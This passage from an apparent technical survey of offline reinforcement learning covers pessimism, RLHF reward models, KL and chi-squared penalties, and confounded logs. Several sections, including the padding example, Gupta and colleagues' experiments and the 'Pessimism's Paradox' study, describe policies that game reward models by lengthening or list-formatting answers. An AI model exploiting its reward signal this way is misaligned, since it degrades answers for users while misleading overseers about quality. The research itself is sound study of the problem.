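The first step holds because V(π̂) is at least L(π̂), and the second because no policy has a higher L than π̂. So π̂ is worse than π by at most the amount by which the company undervalued π, which is small if the log covers π well. Since the log covers the baseline well, the policy chosen by pessimism can be only slightly worse than the baseline. If the log also covers the best policy well, the chosen policy is nearly as good as the best. A company that picks the policy with the highest estimate needs accurate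 estimates for every policy it considers, because one large overestimate can lead it to choose a bad policy.

The proof assumes that the confidence set contains the true reward function. If rewards are not linear in the features, or visitors' tastes changed after the log ended, a lower limit can be too high, and the guarantee then fails.

For a linear model with ridge regression, a common way of calculating the lower limit for an action with features φ is

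⟨θ̂, φ⟩ − β √(φᵀ(Σφᵢφᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹φ)

where I is the identity matrix and β depends on the confidence level and on an assumed limit on the size of θ*. With 10,000 records of the item (1, 1) and λ = 1, the square root is 0.01 for that item and 1.06 for the close match (1.5, 0). With a million records, it falls to 0.001 for the first but is still 1.06 for the second. The formula thus shows the gap that the ridge prediction of 0.6 concealed.

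### What pessimism does in the two-feature example

With rewards between 0 and 1, each untried item could be worth as little as 0.2, so a pessimistic company keeps the baseline's item, which is worth 0.8. Like the greedy company, it forgoes 0.1 per visit forever, because more records of the same item never raise the lower limit of 0.2 on the untried items.

A better analysis of the log could not avoid this loss, because the log cannot rule out the rival weights, under which the close match would earn only 0.3. If the company considers only the true and the rival weights, switching raises its expected reward only if it gives the true ones a probability above 5/6, and it would have to base that probability on something other than the log. Pessimism helps the company choose a policy despite its ignorance about the untried items, but it provides no new information about them.

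Jiang and Xie point out that one can minimize the largest possible regret instead of maximizing the lowest possible value, and that the two rules sometimes choose different policies. Here both rules keep the baseline. Its regret is at most 0.2 per visit, since no item can earn more than 1, while switching to the close match would have a regret of 0.8 if the hit turned out to earn 1 and the close match 0.2.

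A pessimistic choice can differ from the baseline's. Suppose the service loses the rights to the baseline's item and must choose between the other two. A pessimistic company would choose the even mix, which is certain to be worth 0.6, although neither item has ever been in the slot. It would miss this option if it calculated a lower limit for each item separately, because the mix would then also appear to be worth as little as 0.2.

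### When actions affect later states

In a problem with several steps, the company may not know where an untried action leads, what rewards are available there or what to do next. Inverse propensity weighting quickly becomes impractical, because the weight for a whole session is the product of the weights at every step. Suppose a baseline tosses a coin between two options at each of 20 steps. A new policy that always takes the first option would match the baseline's choices in only about one session in a million. Jiang and Xie use a similar example to show how much data this wastes, since if the options never change the state, a moderate number of records is enough to learn each option's reward.

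Most methods therefore estimate the value of each action in each state, including the rewards that follow. Pessimistic value iteration, which Jin, Yang and Wang introduced and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, works backwards from the last step:

value of an action = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − penalty

The penalty is larger where the log has fewer relevant records. Suppose a walking robot's recordings stop whenever it starts to fall. What happens next is unknown, so the method gives the final recorded state a low value, which in turn lowers the value of the steps that led to it. The robot learns to avoid stumbling even if the stumble earned a good reward.

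Jiang and Xie extend the guarantee to such problems. The loss compared with a policy π is at most proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of records and C is the largest ratio of how often π visits a state-action pair to how often the data contain it. The data do not need to cover other policies.

The theorem requires more of the model than the single-step version does. The set of functions the company considers must include the true value function of every candidate policy. The set must also satisfy *Bellman completeness* for the policy π: if any function in the set is used as the value of the next state, the resulting value function for the previous step must also be in the set. Adding functions to the set can break this condition, so a larger neural network is not a reliable way to meet it.

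Many practical algorithms model only the value function of the best policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that this is not enough, even when the log covers the best policy, the function set includes that policy's value function, and Bellman completeness holds.

In their counterexample, a learner first chooses between two doors. One leads to room A and the other to room B, each through many possible corridors. The baseline always takes the same action in both rooms. This action is best in room B, but in room A the best action is one of two others, and the log does not show which. Both rooms are worth the same under the best action, so knowing the best policy's values in the corridors does not help the learner choose a door. It should go to room B, where it knows what to do, but it has to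 find out which door leads there.

The door to room B is also slightly more likely to give a reward. If the chances differ by Δ, the learner needs on the order of 1/Δ² records to detect the difference. The log consists of separate steps, so the learner could instead look for a corridor that appears in two records, one in which someone enters it from a door and one in which someone leaves it for a room. With enough corridors, such a match is rare. The number of records required therefore has no fixed limit, even though the learner has only four value functions to consider and the log covers the best policy well.

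Liu, Snyder and Wei conclude that the loss has two sources. *Estimation error* comes from not knowing the value function accurately, and *decision complexity* arises when no policy does well under every possibility still open. The two-feature example is a simple case of decision complexity. They show that decision complexity is limited if, for example, the best action is better than the others by a clear margin, or the objective penalises departures from a reference policy.

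### Good results with the wrong reward

The penalty for leaving the data can influence an agent so strongly that the rewards hardly matter. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) took standard datasets recorded from simulated robots and replaced the rewards with zeros, random values or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained agents on each version with ordinary offline algorithms and scored them on the true task, which was to run forwards as fast as possible. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert performance. The table shows results for ATAC, an algorithm with a proven pessimistic guarantee.

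| Recordings | Average score in the data | Imitation of the data | True reward | Zero reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, mixed policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |

On the first set of recordings, agents trained on zero or reversed rewards did better than agents trained on the true rewards. All of these agents did much better than agents that copied the data. Shin, Dragan and Brown had also noticed that offline algorithms can do well with zero or random rewards, but had not fully explained why.

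Li, Misra and colleagues attribute the effect to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. A hopper recording ends when the one-legged robot falls over, so the longest recordings are of robots that stayed upright, and in this data set those robots also travelled furthest. A pessimistic agent treats anything beyond the recordings as the worst possible outcome, so it tries to stay in familiar states as long as it can, which means staying upright and hopping on. The half-cheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps however well the robot runs, so staying within them takes no particular skill. The agents with wrong rewards scored below the average of the data on the half-cheetah task.

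They also prove more generally that if the algorithm is pessimistic enough and every policy that stays within the data is close to the best, the agent will do well when trained with any of a wide class of reward functions, which need not include the true one.

The effect depends on the algorithm. On the walker's medium recordings, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward. The agents with wrong rewards also benefited somewhat, indirectly, from the true one. For each data set and type of reward, Li, Misra and colleagues used the true score to choose among up to four levels of pessimism, which a company without access to the true reward could not do.

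Given these results, good offline performance is only weak evidence that an agent has learned the reward. If the streaming service replaced every reward in its log with zero and then chose a policy pessimistically, it would stay with the baseline's item and earn 0.8 per visit, the same as with an accurate reward model for that item. Li, Misra and colleagues recommend training a second agent on wrong rewards and comparing the two. The half-cheetah's score fell from 91.5 to 46.4 with wrong rewards, so the reward made a large difference. The hopper's score on the medium recordings did not fall, so its 84.8 is no evidence that the agent used the reward.

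A pessimistic agent may also keep to the wrong behaviour when the rewards are correct, if the data favour that behaviour. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that relabelling the rewards may not remove a social bias from the records. More varied data would give the agent other behaviours to choose from, but would also make it depend more on the reward being correct. For example, the hopper recordings from mixed policies led to a higher score than the medium recordings when the reward was correct, but a much lower score when it was reversed.

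## Reward models trained on human comparisons

The logs considered so far contain a reward for each action. A company that trains a chatbot has no such reward for each answer, so it asks people which of two answers they prefer and infers rewards from their choices. A policy trained to maximise those rewards can produce answers very different from the ones people compared.

### From choices to rewards

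*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which starts with a language model that has learned to imitate example answers. This model is the baseline policy, a user's prompt is the context, and a complete answer is the action. The baseline policy writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person picks the better one in each pair.

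The *Bradley–Terry model* connects these choices to rewards. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, a person prefers the first with probability

σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 5 has a 99.3% chance. The company fits its reward model by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable.

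It then trains the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to increase

average predicted reward − β × (KL divergence from the baseline)

The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to answers that the reward model can score reliably. For any reward function r, the best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its baseline probability times exp(r/β). The reward therefore equals β times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the baseline probability, plus a constant for each prompt. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses this formula to fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO can ignore the constant because it cancels in every comparison.

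### What comparisons identify

If people compared the same two answers endlessly, the company would learn the exact probability p that they prefer the first, and from it the reward difference log(p/(1 − p)), but nothing else. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the differences between them, so comparisons can't identify the overall level of reward. This is harmless when the policy only has to choose among answers to the same prompt, because the shift leaves their order unchanged. The level would matter if the company wanted to know which prompts its chatbot handles badly.

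In the linear model, each comparison provides information about the feature difference x = φ₁ − φ₂, and the explored subspace is the span of these differences. A direction orthogonal to all of them is harmless only if it is also orthogonal to the feature differences between answers a new policy might give.

For example, suppose an answer has two features, completeness and length. In every pair that people compared, one answer was one unit more complete and one unit longer, and people preferred it 73% of the time. The comparisons then show that the two weights add up to 1. If the true weights are 1.2 for completeness and −0.2 for length, people dislike padding, but the minimum-norm fit gives each feature a weight of 0.5. A policy that pads its answers by four units then gains 2 in predicted reward and loses 0.8 in true reward.

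Some developers ask people to rank several answers at once and then split each ranking into pairs, as Zhu and colleagues describe for OpenAI's InstructGPT. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, but all six feature differences are combinations of just three of them. The extra pairs therefore improve precision without covering any more directions in feature space.

When each answer has its own separate reward, the comparisons identify all the differences in reward if and only if they link the answers into one connected network. For example, if people compare A with B and C with D but never compare answers across the pairs, the data cannot show which pair is better.

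### An error bound that ignores unexplored directions

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂. With n comparisons and d features, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

Here Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the comparisons, λ is a small positive number, C is a constant and B is an assumed limit on the length of θ*. The number γ becomes very small when the model allows large reward differences. People prefer an answer whose reward is 5 higher in 99.3% of cases and one whose reward is 7 higher in 99.9%, so telling these differences apart takes many comparisons.

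Leaving λ aside, the norm on the left side defines the squared length of an error vector e as the average of (e·x)² over the comparisons. This is the average squared error in the predicted reward differences for the pairs in the data. In the padding example, the error is (−0.7, 0.7) and every x is (1, 1), so the length is zero. A measure of length that can be zero for a nonzero vector is called a *semi-norm*.

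This is why the bound can shrink towards zero for any set of comparisons, even the same pair repeated n times. Adding λI makes every nonzero error count, but an error of length ℓ in an unexplored direction counts for only √λ·ℓ, while the right side is at least C√λ·B. So the bound limits ℓ only to a multiple of B, which the assumption about the size of θ* already did.

To choose a policy, Zhu and colleagues take all the parameters that satisfy the bound as a confidence set and apply pessimism. If f is the right side of the bound and c is a policy's average feature vector, they score the policy by

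(c − v)·θ̂ − f √( (c − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(c − v) )

and choose the policy with the highest score. The new element is the reference vector v, which they subtract because comparisons contain information only about differences.

In the paper's example of why the reference vector v is useful, two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparisons reveal nothing about the first weight, which adds the same amount to both rewards. Without a reference vector, the square root for the first answer is about 100 when λ is 0.0001, and it grows without limit as λ shrinks. It is this large only because the first weight is unknown, even though that weight doesn't affect which answer has the higher reward. Subtracting v = (1, 0) from the first answer's features leaves (0, 1), and the square root is then at most 1.

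### Four answers and one rare comparison

Zhu and colleagues also construct a case in which a greedy policy keeps failing no matter how much data it has. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is always 0, and they include its weight only because they require the weights to sum to zero.

| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
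| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Out of n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B and one is between B and C. The comparisons between A and B measure the second weight well. The estimate of the first weight depends on the single comparison between B and C, which B wins by chance with probability σ(−1), or about 0.27. If B wins, the estimated first weight is positive, unless the results for A and B are so lopsided that the limit on the size of the weights interferes. With a positive first weight, A appears better than D and B appears better than C, so the greedy policy chooses A or B. Either choice loses at least 1 compared with D.

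The expected loss in a large data set is therefore about 0.27. Zhu and colleagues count fewer of the bad cases in their proof and get 0.13, which is enough for their theorem that the loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

The construction depends on comparisons between B and C being rare: the data always contain one, but its share shrinks as 1/n. If 1% of the comparisons were between B and C, 10,000 comparisons would include 100 of them, and the chance that B won half or more would be below 1 in 100,000. If there were none, the likelihood would not depend on the first weight, and the fitting method would have to determine it. The theorem shows that a greedy policy can fail even when θ̂ is based on some data in every relevant direction. The semi-norm covers the case where a direction has no data.

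The pessimistic policy does well here if v is zero, which is C's feature vector. The scores for A and B then include the badly measured first weight and receive a large penalty. D's advantage over C is the second weight, which equals A's advantage over B, so it can be estimated accurately from the data. The policy chooses D once n is large, although nobody compared D with anything.

This success depends on the reference vector. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the feature vector that appears most often in the data, which in this example is B's. Relative to B, A's advantage is well measured, and the badly measured weight affects C and D instead. The pessimistic policy would then choose A and lose 1. This is consistent with their guarantee, which ensures a small loss only if the data cover the best policy's features after subtracting the reference vector v. One comparison cannot establish which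 pair is safer, and if the first weight were +1 instead of −1, the two reference vectors would swap results.

### Refitting the reward model as the policy moves

Ackermann and colleagues consider a different reason why unlimited comparisons of baseline answers may not be enough. They assume that no reward model in the available class matches human preferences everywhere. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to a point and shorter ones beyond it, but the reward model must be a straight-line function of length. A line fitted to the baseline's short answers slopes upwards. Once the policy writes long answers, the line that best fits them slopes downwards, and comparing more short answers will not reveal this.

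Their remedy, off-policy corrected reward modelling, refits the reward model to the old comparisons, using inverse propensity weights based on each policy's probability of writing both answers. A few long answers in the old data can then count for more than many short ones. This helps when the model class is wrong, but if every x is (1, 1), the reward model's weight on padding stays as uncertain as before.

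In theory, a language model gives every possible answer some positive probability, so the support condition holds, but the weights can still be enormous. If two answers are each 100 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the current policy is 1.5 times as likely as the baseline to write each token, the weight for the pair is about 10³⁵.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts and on short chatbot answers. They used a large reward model in place of human judges to label the training pairs and score the results. The table shows the percentage of cases in which this model rated the trained policy's answer higher than the reference answer in the data set.

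| Language model and task | DPO | Fixed reward model | Refitted reward model, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

Only the first row averages several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the large reward model as labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

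It is less clear that the reweighting caused these gains. To limit the weights, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 10³⁵ into about 1.08. At each stage, they also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original baseline. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with the updated penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. Most of the gain at two stages therefore came from updating the penalty.

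### Why a KL penalty may be too weak

A fixed KL penalty can also be too lenient. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that it does too little to discourage answers that are rare in the data. For example, suppose the baseline writes a certain answer once in 10,000 times. The answer appears about twice in 10,000 comparisons, so the reward model could easily predict a reward of 1 for it when the true reward is 0. If every other answer has a predicted reward of 0 and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the answer's odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, and gives this answer 69% of the time. The penalty is then about 0.57, less than the 0.69 gain in predicted reward.

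Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio of the new to the baseline probability. In the same example, z + log z must equal about 11, so z is about 8.8 and the policy gives the answer less than 0.1% of the time. As the predicted reward rises, z grows exponentially under a KL penalty but eventually only linearly under χPO. The added term corresponds to a chi-squared penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues also preferred to KL.

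Huang and colleagues prove that χPO has the usual guarantee of pessimistic methods, so the data need to cover only the policy one hopes to match. The result assumes that the baseline policy generated the answers in the data and that the class of policies includes the ideal one.

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) also gives evidence that KL distance is a poor measure of the danger of reward hacking. They trained policies to write summaries with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, and with their own two pessimistic methods. The REINFORCE policy stayed closer to the reference policy in KL distance, yet it made its summaries longer to get higher scores. The pessimistic policies moved further away, but their summaries stayed roughly as long as the summaries people had preferred. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025)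 similarly made the reward model itself pessimistic and found good policies at a large KL distance, without needing a KL penalty to prevent reward hacking.

### Pessimism about preferences

Gupta and colleagues' main method, P3O, learns the probability that people prefer one answer to another, without assuming that each answer has a reward. It looks for a policy that does well against any opponent. This allows for circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but pessimism can then have a perverse effect.

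Suppose people always prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and nobody has compared answer 3 with either. Let the policy give answer 3 with probability q and answer 1 otherwise, and count a tie as half a win. If the opponent gives answer 3, the policy ties when it also gives answer 3 and, in the worst case, loses when it gives answer 1, so its win rate is q/2. If the opponent gives answer 1, the worst-case win rate is (1 − q)/2. The lower of these two rates is highest at q = 1/2, so the pessimistic policy gives answer 3 half the time. Giving it less often would lower the worst-case win rate against an opponent that gives answer 3.

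Gupta and colleagues remove the problem by restricting the opponent to answers that the data cover. The policy then gives answer 1 every time. They prove that their policy is at least as good as any policy the data cover, up to an error term. In their language-model experiments, they drop the restriction because the reference policy is already similar to the one that produced the data.

For summaries, Gupta and colleagues used a policy with 770 million parameters and a preference model with 3 billion. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the results, and P3O's summaries won 65% of comparisons with DPO's and 63% with REINFORCE's. For helpful dialogue, with models of 8 billion parameters, P3O won 69% of comparisons with DPO and 54% with REINFORCE, but only 33% with Nash-EMA, a method without pessimism. Nash-EMA's answers were 40–50% longer, and more than half of them were lists. When the researchers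 instructed the judge to reward brevity as well as helpfulness, P3O did much better against Nash-EMA. The results therefore depend partly on whether the judge has the same bias toward length that the policies learned to exploit.

### Ensembles

χPO's guarantee requires the reference policy to have written the answers. Companies often use comparisons of answers from other models, as in the public data set UltraFeedback, which includes answers from GPT-4. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a method for this case called PEPO. It splits the comparisons into separate parts, trains one policy on each part and combines them by taking, after a correction, the lowest probability that any of them gives an answer. An answer is likely only if all the policies agree on it.

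They trained on UltraFeedback and measured how often a judge preferred the new model's answers to the starting model's:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with added imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Each figure comes from the method's best point in training. Plain DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got worse, while PEPO's win rates levelled off if the ensemble was large enough. Ensembles with too many members also performed worse, because each member had fewer comparisons to learn from.

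The proof covers only a finite table of prompts and answers, and the number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of answers. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the evidence for PEPO in language models comes from the experiments. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies pessimism for a model that writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Its proof of a benefit is similarly limited, because it covers only simplified linear and two-layer models.

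An ensemble can also miss an unexplored direction completely. In the padding example, minimum-norm fits to separate parts of the data would all give length a weight of about 0.5, so taking the lowest estimate would provide no protection. PEPO's members start from the same language model, so they could share an error in this way.

### A contrary result

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping a policy closer to its reference during training on fixed comparisons led to more reward hacking later. The researchers trained the language model Qwen3-14B on UltraFeedback with DPO at three values of β, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each version further against the average score of three small reward models and measured its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured hacking by adding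 up the periods when predicted reward had risen more than accuracy, relative to their starting values. The result was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle value and 145.8 at the highest.

This is weak evidence that strictness caused the hacking. Three results would by chance fall into increasing order one time in six, and Sahoo and colleagues give no standard errors. They also made the second-stage penalty proportional to β, so the runs differed in both stages.

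The measure is fragile. The gap between predicted reward and accuracy was negative for most of training, and at the lowest β it reached −3 million. The formula divides accuracy by its starting value plus about one ten-millionth, so a first batch with no correct answers followed by a batch with one third correct would produce a gap of about this size.

Their explanation does not fit the measurements well either. They argue that a high β makes the policy's answers less varied, which makes the reward models easier to exploit. But the three policies' answers were almost equally varied after the first stage, and in the second stage the strictest policy's answers became slightly more varied. They even derive in their appendix that variety does not fall as β rises. The three reward models did disagree more at higher β, with average disagreements of 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09.

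Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test more values of β and more kinds of model. Their concern is still reasonable, because staying close to a reference policy is safe only if the reward model's data cover that policy's answers. Their reward models learned from general chatbot answers but then scored solutions to mathematics problems.

### Can pretrained features fill the gap?

A reward model usually starts from a language model trained on far more text than any set of comparisons contains, so one could expect it to judge answers unlike any that people compared. The linear theory partly supports this, since answer D in the four-answer example needed no comparisons of its own. If pretraining represents a new answer with features that already vary in the data, the reward model can score it correctly.

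*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) provides some evidence that better features help. It repeatedly adapted a reward model to the current policy's answers during training, and the policy learned faster and did better on a separate evaluation set. The result also suggests that the original pretrained features were not enough, since adapting them would otherwise not have helped.

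Pretraining can teach a model to recognise padding without teaching it how much people dislike it. Gupta and colleagues built the reward model in their dialogue experiment from a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, yet the REINFORCE policy learned to format nearly every answer as a list. Theoretical guarantees are weaker when training changes the features. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear reward models, but the new bound contains terms that do not shrink as n grows, and they leave open whether these terms can be removed.

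A company can test whether a particular reward model generalises by collecting new comparisons. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking people about the pair whose feature difference x has the largest value of √(xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x), the pair that the existing data cover worst. In the padding example, the company could show people two equally complete answers, one of them four units longer. The reward model predicts that 88% will prefer the longer answer, but under the true weights only 31% will. Twenty such comparisons would usually be enough to expose the error.

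## Records that omit part of what happened

If a company's baseline has never tried an action, the company can fill that gap by trying it. Another gap can remain even when the baseline has tried every action many times, if the records omit something that influenced both the choice of action and the result. Statisticians call such an influence an *unmeasured confounder*.

In *Deconfounded Warm-Start Thompson Sampling with Applications to Precision Medicine*, Jaiswal, Keyvanshokooh and Cao (2025) describe clinicians choosing between medication and physical therapy for patients with a chronic disease. Patients with severe symptoms tend to get more aggressive medication and have worse outcomes, so an analyst who ignores severity may wrongly conclude that medication is the less effective treatment. As an invented example, suppose half the patients have severe symptoms, and clinicians give medication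 to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Everyone else gets therapy.

| Chance of recovery | Mild cases | Severe cases | Average in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Physical therapy | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 |

Medication works better for both groups, but therapy looks better in records that omit severity. Some patients in each group received each treatment, and more records would only make the estimates of 0.58 and 0.70 more precise.

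Inverse propensity weighting can correct the comparison if the log contains the probability the clinician used for each patient. Weighting each medicated patient by 1/0.8 or 1/0.2 gives an average of 0.70 for medication, and the same method gives 0.55 for therapy. These are the correct averages over all patients, even though the log omits severity. Clinicians rarely write down these probabilities, but a software baseline can log them. An analyst who has to estimate them from records without severity would get 0.5 for everyone, and the error would remain.

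### What a regression on the visible features estimates

*Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data* (Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in a linear model. Each context has d features, and each action has its own list of d weights. The log includes every action and reward but only L of the features. In the paper's main example, doctors choose doses of chemotherapy, and privacy rules remove the patients' socioeconomic characteristics from the records. Those characteristics may have affected both the dose and the outcome.

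They prove that such a log never identifies the weights, whatever the baseline policy. Their proof relies on the log containing no information about how the hidden features vary. For example, a hidden feature that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and has a weight of 2 produces the same rewards as one that is equally likely to be 0 or 2 and has a weight of 1. Knowing the hidden feature's units would let the company resolve this ambiguity, but a more harmful one could remain.

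Consider one action with one visible and one hidden feature, whose true weights are 1 and 2. Suppose that in the cases where the baseline takes this action, both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. An analyst who regresses the reward on the visible feature x alone gets, with unlimited data,

E[x · reward] / E[x²] = 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2

When x is higher by 1, the reward is higher by 2 on average. Half of that increase comes from x itself, and half comes from the hidden feature, which is on average higher by 0.5 and has a weight of 2. The coefficient of 2 on x is therefore correct for predicting rewards in the baseline's own cases, and held-out records from the baseline would confirm it.

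The baseline determines which cases get the action, so it also affects the correlation between the features in those cases. Suppose a new policy gives the action mostly when one feature is high and the other is low, so that the correlation is −0.5. The right coefficient is then 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0, and the visible feature no longer predicts the reward.

| Weights (visible, hidden) | Coefficient in the baseline's cases | Coefficient in the new policy's cases |
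|---|---|---|
| Truth (1, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Rival (3, −2) | 2 | 4 |

The rival weights fit the log exactly as well as the true ones. The scatter around the regression line is also the same, because the part of the hidden feature that x does not predict is as likely to be positive as negative. Knowing that the correlation is 0.5 would not help the analyst choose between the two sets of weights. The baseline has explored both features, so a log that also recorded the hidden feature would determine both weights.

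Proposition 1 of Tennenholtz and colleagues gives the general result. With unlimited data, the regression for each action converges to

b = w_visible + R₁₁⁻¹R₁₂ w_hidden

Here R₁₁ is the matrix of average products of the visible features with one another, and R₁₂ is the matrix of average products of visible features with hidden ones. Both are averaged over the cases where the baseline took the action. The log determines R₁₁ but not R₁₂.

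### How a biased estimate can still help

In the example, the regression shows that w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 2. This is one equation in two unknowns, and every solution has the form

(w₁, w₂) = (1.6, 0.8) + t × (−0.5, 1)

The true weights correspond to t = 1.2. A learner that can now observe both features needs to estimate only t. It takes each new reward, subtracts the reward that (1.6, 0.8) predicts, and fits t to the remainder.

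With L visible features, the log provides L equations for each action. Tennenholtz and colleagues project the new data onto the directions these equations do not determine, which reduces the unknown dimensions from d to d − L. A log with 25 of 30 features would leave five numbers to learn for each action instead of 30.

However, the company can write the equation only if it knows the 0.5, which comes from R₁₂. If it ignored the hidden feature and assumed a correlation of 0, the equation would give a visible weight of 2, and a learner that treated this as certain could never correct it.

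Tennenholtz and colleagues propose to estimate R₁₂ by querying the baseline. For each new patient, the learner sees all the features and asks the clinician which dose they would have prescribed, but it can give a different dose. The patients for whom the clinician names a given dose form a sample of that dose's cases with no features missing, and the average products in this sample estimate R₁₂. The clinician has to cooperate and answer as they would have acted at the time. Querying the baseline is much easier in their other example, a traffic-light controller whose old records lack the vehicle types that its cameras now recognise, because the company can run the old software. A separate data set from the same baseline with every feature recorded could also be used to estimate R₁₂.

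Their algorithm builds on an optimistic method called OFUL. If the company knows the equations exactly, the bound on its regret over T rounds with K actions falls from about d√(KT) to about (d − L)√(KT). If it has to estimate R₁₂ as it goes, the bound becomes

(1 + f)(d − L)√(KT)

where f measures how hard the equations are to estimate. In the worst case, f is roughly (L(d − L))^(1/4) divided by the baseline's probability of taking its rarest action. With 30 actions that probability is at most 1/30. If d is 30 and L is 25, f can then be about 100, and (1 + f)(d − L) is about 500, far above the original 30. The real regret may be much lower than the bound, but the theorem does not support the statement in their appendix that the old data can only improve performance.

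Their simulations were more encouraging. With 30 features, 30 actions and a log of a million records, regret fell substantially as the log included more of the features, even when the algorithm had to estimate R₁₂. Reducing the number of records made little difference as long as the log remained large. The algorithm performed best with much less exploration than the theory prescribes. The simulated world satisfied every assumption of the method, including that new contexts come from the same distribution as the old ones.

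### Other ways to correct for a hidden variable

Jaiswal and colleagues avoid consulting the baseline by assuming more about the features. In their model, only a few visible features matter, and the hidden features affect the visible ones linearly. The doubly debiased lasso uses this structure to estimate the visible features' weights from the log. Their algorithm uses these estimates as its prior, drops visible features whose weights appear near zero, and learns the hidden features' weights from scratch by Thompson sampling.

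In simulations with two treatments, up to 100 visible features and three hidden ones, Jaiswal and colleagues' algorithm had lower regret over 1,000 rounds than both ordinary Thompson sampling and the algorithm of Tennenholtz and colleagues. The second comparison is hard to interpret because the two methods also explore differently. The cut-off for dropping features also relied on knowledge of the true weights, which a real trial would not have. The algorithm also did well in a virtual trial of blood-pressure medication based on a US health survey, especially in the early rounds. They prove no bound on its regret.

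If the company still can't observe the hidden variable, its records may contain other information that can substitute for an experiment. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines several sources of such information. One is an *instrumental variable*, which influences the action but affects the reward only through the action. For example, suppose every patient gets medication on days when the physical therapist is away. If these absences are unrelated to how ill the patients are, the recovery rate on those days is 0.70, the correct average for medication. Another source is a *proxy*, a recorded variable that reflects the hidden one. The number of earlier hospital visits, for example, can be a proxy for severity.

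Liao and colleagues treat confounding and poor coverage as separate problems with separate remedies. They first use instruments and proxies, possibly from different data sets, to identify the rewards, and then choose a policy pessimistically to allow for limited data. For linear models with a fixed number of features, they prove that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N with N records, provided the assumptions about the instruments and proxies hold. If the therapist tended to be away in the flu season, when patients recover more slowly, the method would give a precise but wrong answer.

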